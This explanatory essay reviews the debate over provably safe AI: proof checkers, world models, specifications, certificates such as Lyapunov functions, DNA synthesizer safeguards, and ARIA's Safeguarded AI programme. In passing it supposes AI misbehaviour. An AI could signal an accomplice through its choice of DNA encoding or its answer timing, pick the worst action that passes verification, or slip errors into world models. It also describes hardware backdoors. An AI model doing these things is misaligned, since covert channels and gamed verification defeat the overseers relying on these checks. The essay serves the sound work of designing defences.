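The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite is 300 lines of Python. A powerful AI would find the proofs, so people would need to understand only the specification and a checker like this one.

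The checker would run on secure hardware between the AI and the synthesizer. Tegmark and Omohundro call this arrangement a provable contract, by analogy with the "smart contracts" that control payments on a blockchain. A higher-level contract would set the rules for changing the others, for example by a vote. An AI could write programs and proofs but would never be allowed to write the checker.

The part of this case that relies on AI to prove theorems has become much stronger since 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that could prove 82.6% of Metamath's theorems and predicted rapid progress. Three years later, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

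The proposal also avoids proving anything about a large neural network. The network can run any computation, as long as it outputs a proof about the action it proposes. The first objection in Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro agrees that verifying the network itself probably won't work for transformers.

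Tegmark and Omohundro go further and expect that most of the powerful programs people deploy will not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. An AI would discover a method, and then it or another AI would rewrite the method as ordinary code with a proof. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, in which case some neural networks would remain in use, along with their risks.

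### What a missing proof means

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to controlling very powerful AI. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any claim true in every model of the axioms has a proof. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a malicious AI may find.

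This is right for a fully described finite machine, but it leaves out the length of the proof. A controller with 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. If it can never reach a dangerous state, a proof exists, because a prover could in principle list every state the controller can reach. But nobody could write out that list if it included a large share of the possible states. The controller could therefore be safe without anyone ever being able to prove it.

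Failure to find a proof shows little about whether a machine is safe unless somebody designed the machine to have a short proof. Omohundro accepts this condition, and in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) he stresses that the aim is to design systems that people can prove safe. Chip designers already do something similar by following rules that keep a circuit's behaviour simple enough to predict.

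### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the idea into a general framework. Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann are among the paper's 17 authors. The framework has three parts: a world model, a specification, and a verifier that establishes how far an AI's output meets the specification in that model. The paper ranks versions of each part by how much safety they would give if they worked:

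| Part | A weak version | A very strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that provably follows from the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges' general impressions | A formal account of everything people want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

The guarantee can be a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, such as "this reaction overheats in at most one run in a million". Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind because tests can miss problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

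Dalrymple and colleagues describe two DNA machines. One is a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which they list among the easier tasks. The other is a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a cautious limit. Much of the later dispute comes from critics attacking the agent while defenders defend the synthesizer.

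### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson, whose 2024 critique Ammann answers point by point, argues that a proof can only be about symbols. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs, but they proved nothing about the parachute, the wind or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of it.

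Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. Anyone who proves that an action is safe in a world model still has to convince people that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather engineers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down where a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the model. It doesn't make the guarantee any stronger than the model, as their own formula shows. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, an action that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

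(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose each step lasts a second and ε is one in 10,000:

| Length of the guarantee | Steps | Probability of safety is at least |
|---|---|---|
| A minute | 60 | 99.4% |
| An hour | 3,600 | 70% |
| A day | 86,400 | 0.02% |

The real probability after a day may be much higher, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so. To get back to 99.4% for a whole day, the model would have to be about 1,400 times as reliable at each step.

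### Short guarantees with a fallback

Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to cover short periods at best. Ammann thinks short periods are often enough, and describes a design that pairs an advanced, untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one. The advanced controller may do anything that leaves the system in a state from which the simple one can still make it safe.

Suppose a laboratory's backup cooling works as long as a reaction is below 80 degrees, and the advanced controller can raise the temperature by at most 5 degrees per step. At 69 degrees, two more steps can take it to 79 at most, so the advanced controller may continue. At 72 degrees, two more steps could take it to 82, so the backup takes over at the next step, while the temperature is still at most 77. The proof about the advanced controller has to cover at most two steps, because only the simple backup needs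 a long-term guarantee. The self-driving cars that always keep a verified emergency trajectory work similarly.

Designers can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds considers this an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. That objection seems a little unfair, since the guarantee was always relative to a model that might be wrong, but it does mean that the proof is only one layer of protection.

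Guarantees that cover only a short time help much less with DNA. Before the synthesizer starts, doing nothing is an excellent fallback. Once the DNA has left the machine, no backup controller can recall it, and any harm may come years later. A proof of harmlessness would have to cover all that time in advance.

### Simulating a human body

Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal" cell, which has about 2 billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as simple as the minimal cell, simulating a body for one year would take almost 10^18 times as much computation.

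A simulation also needs data about the initial state of what it simulates. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a fragment of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and it would describe only one person. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

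Hatfield-Dodds says proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and are still discovering new kinds in the gut.

The size of the simulation understates the difficulty, because a simulation follows one body from one starting point and a safety proof has to cover everyone who might be exposed. If the only available proof went through people one at a time, it would need a separate simulation for each possible body.

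### Models that allow more than reality does

Ammann replies that a safety proof needs a sound over-approximation rather than a precise prediction. This is a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, so if no path in the model leads to harm, no path in reality does either. A model that only bounds the temperature below 50 degrees is very imprecise, but it is enough to prove that nothing boils.

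Suppose a valve leaks between 0 and 2 litres of gas an hour, and a fan can remove 6. Engineers who aren't sure of the true leak rate can write "between 0 and 5" in the model, and the proof that the fan keeps up still works. If they write "between 0 and 10", the model is still sound, but the proof fails. The most cautious model, which allows anything to happen, is certainly sound, but nobody can prove anything useful in it.

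This method handles missing data by replacing exact values with ranges, and it can handle people in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could give each person a set of possible behaviours without saying how likely each one is. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

For DNA, Ammann proposes modelling only how a virus gets into a cell, not the rest of the body. A prover would pair each protein encoded by the virus's genes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 kinds of surface protein, the prover would have 90,000 small problems to solve instead of one impossible one. Some harmless products would also fail the test, including useful gene therapies,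 which have to enter cells to work.

This is a much better plan than simulating a body, but it has gaps. Some viruses, such as herpesviruses, need several of their proteins to work together to enter a cell, so a model that considers only pairs would not be sound. The claim also covers only viruses, but DNA can cause harm in other ways, such as by giving bacteria a toxin gene. And each small problem still involves a claim about every way two large molecules can meet, which simulating one meeting cannot settle. The full plan includes finding an antibody against each dangerous protein and refusing to synthesize any fragment for which no antibody can work. Ammann accepts that this plan is too hard for current methods.

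Hatfield-Dodds declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, describes the agenda as vaporware, and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter replies that the paper was less than a year old and that its supporters had not promised large results so soon.

The disagreement is about whether any model of a complex system can make claims weak enough to be certainly true but strong enough to prove something. Such a model is clearly possible for a tank or a fan, but nobody has produced one for the effects of new DNA on people.

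Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general argument for optimism. An AI must predict the world well to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI can become that dangerous, good enough world models must be possible. But a safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can choose one that depends on easily predicted parts of the world. For example, an AI might know that one particular virus is deadly long before anyone could prove that another is harmless.

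### Flaws in other people's systems

In the same online debate, a software developer raised an objection that applies even when a program interacts only with other software. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet, and the requests trigger a bug that nobody knows about. The program's author may have proved that the program does what it should. But proving that it harms nothing else would require a specification that describes this unknown bug in a system the author doesn't control.

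An over-approximation doesn't help the sender much. If the model allows any system on the internet to fail in response to any message, the only provably safe program is one that sends nothing.

The better reply follows Omohundro's advice to design systems for proof. If the owner of the database proves that no message can corrupt it or give an attacker control, senders don't have to prove that their messages are harmless. The specification describes the owner's own system, and the unknown bug would show up as a failed proof. People have already verified software on this scale, and AI is making such verification cheaper. Omohundro adds that proofs about software are enough only if attackers have no way in except the intended digital channels.

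This approach doesn't carry over to biology, because nobody can redesign the human body so that it provably withstands every sequence.

### A list of pathogens and harm to humans

Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had in mind a synthesizer that makes only sequences on a permitted list, which a biosafety board might draw up. He says they never meant a machine that decides by itself which DNA is safe for humans. Their 2023 paper is less clear. It says that AI for biochemical design would make no designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so it was natural for critics to think they meant a machine that judges safety itself.

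The possible claims about an order of DNA differ mainly in how much of the world they involve:

| Claim | What somebody must model | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| It matches no pathogen on a list | The order and the list | The list is incomplete |
| It is on a list of permitted sequences | The order and the list | Someone must judge each new sequence |
| Nothing it encodes can carry it into a human cell | Proteins and cell membranes | Building a model that is both sound and useful |
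| It can't harm humans | Bodies, other organisms, and what people do with the DNA | Stating the claim, and then its truth |

A match against a list is easy to state precisely. The rule might be that no run of 50 letters in the order appears in a listed genome. An order of 10,000 letters contains 9,951 such runs, and a computer can look them all up in well under a second. No one else has to supply the synthesizer with a proof, since its record of the lookups is a short proof.

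The claim that does need a proof is that no customer or AI can ever make this synthesizer build a listed sequence. This claim covers every possible input, including malformed files and faked software updates. Engineers have proved similar claims about other software, but here they would also have to decide whether the rule covers fragments that someone could later join into a listed sequence.

Either kind of list leaves people to decide which sequences are dangerous. A list of forbidden sequences lets a dangerous new design through because nobody has listed it. The synthesizer would block that design if it used a list of permitted sequences, but it would also block every harmless new sequence until the board had examined it. Much biological research depends on new sequences, so the board would have many to examine. It would have to judge whether each one is harmless by ordinary scientific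 evidence, and Hatfield-Dodds says the problem has moved to that judgment.

"This DNA can't harm humans" is hard to prove for a different reason. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers every disease and every misuse. Even with a definition, the claim would usually be false in a cautious model, which has to include people who want to cause harm and can combine the DNA with other material. Most sequences would be useful to some of them. Limiting the claim to a small risk, as Dalrymple and colleagues do, would require the probability that someone misuses the DNA, which can't be derived from the laws of physics. The length of the proof hardly matters until there is a definite claim to prove.

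### Choosing among safe answers

Even a good specification leaves the AI some choice, and it could use that choice to hide something. DNA can spell most amino acids in several ways. If a protein has 300 amino acids with three spellings each, 3^300 DNA sequences (about 10^143) encode it. The AI could pass a 475-bit message to an accomplice by choosing among them.

Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. For example, the specification could ask for the first suitable sequence in alphabetical order. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, the specification can limit how many answers qualify. A commenter points out that the AI could still send a signal through the time it takes to answer.

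The same rule would restrain the suggester in the suggester-verifier design, where it could otherwise pick the worst action that passes verification. But for many useful tasks, no one can define a single best answer.

### The machine that the proof describes

A buyer who checks a proof about a synthesizer still has to know that the proof describes the actual machine. Dickson notes that the machine might contain a backdoor or a manufacturing defect. To rule this out, somebody would have to inspect its smallest parts, and giving inspectors that much access creates new security risks.

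Tegmark and Omohundro give an example of such an attack, in which a chip has a hidden capacitor that charges a little each time the chip runs a certain rare instruction, and eventually opens a backdoor. They propose controlling manufacturing and surrounding the hardware with sensors for conditions such as temperature, radiation and movement. If the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its cryptographic keys, and a laboratory device might also destroy its dangerous materials. An attacker could therefore disable the machine by deliberately triggering the sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, which they list as an open problem.

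Ammann would attach a cryptographic signature to link a proof to a particular system. The signature shows that nobody has altered the proof, but the hardware that holds the key must still be sound. Everything the sensors and signatures depend on, including physical assumptions, becomes part of the trusted base.

### One function for infinitely many futures

For many physical systems the claim is easy to state and the model is good, and the difficulty is that there are infinitely many cases. Suppose x is the difference in degrees between a tank's temperature and its target, and the tank drifts back towards the target according to the equation

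dx/dt = −x.

The gap between the tank's temperature and its target shrinks at a rate equal to the size of the gap. The safety claim is that a tank that starts within 10 degrees of the target stays within 10 degrees forever. Simulation can't prove this, because each run follows one starting temperature for a limited time, while the claim covers infinitely many starting temperatures and all future time.

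A single function covers them all. Let V = x². By the ordinary rules of calculus,

dV/dt = 2x × dx/dt = 2x × (−x) = −2x².

This is never positive, so V never increases. If x starts between −10 and 10, V starts at 100 or less and stays there, so x never leaves that range. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't require solving the equation or predicting the temperature at any particular time.

A function like V is called a Lyapunov function. It is one kind of certificate, a compact object whose validity implies the property to be proved. The prover has to find V, but the checker only has to confirm that V starts low enough, that it cannot increase, and that every dangerous state has a higher value.

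Certificates also work with over-approximations. Real tanks stand in draughts and sunlight, so let the model add a disturbance d that can change at any moment in any way, as long as it stays between −5 and 5:

dx/dt = −x + d.

Now dV/dt = −2x² + 2xd, which is at most −2|x| × (|x| − 5), where |x| is the size of x without its sign. This is negative whenever the tank is more than 5 degrees from its target, so V may rise close to the target but must be falling long before x reaches 10. The same V therefore proves the claim for every possible pattern of draughts and sunshine.

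If the model allows disturbances of up to 15, the claim is false, because a steady push of 15 drives the tank 15 degrees away from its target. No certificate exists, however clever the prover is. The engineers have to find better evidence about the disturbances or insulate the tank.

Certificates can also work for systems that behave randomly. Suppose V is never negative and, whatever state the system is in, does not increase on average. Mathematicians call V a supermartingale. The probability that V ever reaches a level c is at most its starting value divided by c. If V starts at 1 and every disaster requires a value of at least 1,000, the probability of a disaster is at most 0.1%, however long the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of proven limit on risk.

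### When an AI has to find the certificate

An engineer can guess V for a tank, but not for a power grid that a neural network controls. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), writes that directly proving that such a network keeps the grid stable may be intractable, because the system has too many states and its parts are too interdependent. The alternative is for the AI to train a second neural network to serve as V, which a small trusted checker then tests. If the test fails, the checker returns a state in which V can increase, and the AI uses that state in the next round of training.

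Ammann expects that checking a certificate will be far cheaper than finding it. For V = x² that is obviously true. For a trained V it depends on the size of the system, because the checker has to establish that V cannot increase in any state at all, and training tests only a sample. One simple method divides the range of each variable into 100 parts and bounds the change in V within each of the resulting boxes. If the checker can handle a billion boxes a second, it needs:

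| Variables | Boxes | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 10 microseconds |
| 6 | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10^20 | More than 3,000 years |

Good verifiers do much better than this by ruling out large regions at once. But the claim "V cannot increase anywhere" has the same form as other safety claims about neural networks, which are hard to verify in the worst case. A learned certificate replaces a claim about the system's whole future with a claim about one moment in each of its states. This is a great improvement, but the check may still be slow.

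A certificate also needs equations for the system, or at least reliable limits on how the system can change. Engineers have these for tanks and, to a large extent, for power grids. Biologists have nothing comparable for a new virus in a human body, so an AI has no inequality to satisfy.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the ideas in the guaranteed safety debate is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan had three parts: a language for world models, specifications and certificates; AI systems trained to use it; and real-world applications. ARIA hoped to show that this worked and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

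In November 2025, ARIA dropped the second part. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple had found every leading AI model of the previous year more capable than he expected. Training special systems to write models and proofs no longer seemed worth the money, because ordinary commercial AI would probably soon be able to write them. He thought it more likely than not that he would choose no team for this work, and ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed.

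Dickson also objected that AI would help with proofs but would not help much with models and specifications until it was already too dangerous. He was right about proofs, where AI's help has come faster than even ARIA planned for. There is much less evidence about whether AI can help with world models. Ammann hopes that AI will suggest parts of a model and look for surprising consequences, while people write and audit the result. If AI did the whole job, a deceptive system could put its own errors into the model.

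ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for training AI into the language and tools, and widened their purpose to include software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. HACMS, an earlier American programme, had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

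Ammann, who now directs the programme, said in May 2026 that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity and may extend to power grids, medical devices and industrial processes as the tools improve. Examples of possible later applications include bioreactors and vaccine supply chains, but not DNA synthesis.

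This order is sensible because the programme begins where world models are most reliable. It also moves the programme towards work that its critics already supported. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

The tools under development are meant for much larger proofs than people write. Ammann wants a shared store of models and proofs where many AI agents can work at once, with new theorems accepted only after their proofs are checked. It would store certificates with their models, along with the counterexamples that refuted earlier attempts. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work on languages for sound over-approximation and a University of Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates.

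Ammann wants these languages to express, among other specifications, an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This closely resembles the suggester-verifier agent's comparison between an action and its fallback. Such a limit would also suit a synthesizer, if someone could estimate the probabilities.

Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people will need to examine these more carefully. Part of the programme aims to help them, for example by having AI look for cases where a specification permits something its writers didn't intend. Dickson's question of whether a proof really belongs to the machine in front of the buyer is also among the problems the programme still has to solve before it ends in late 2027.
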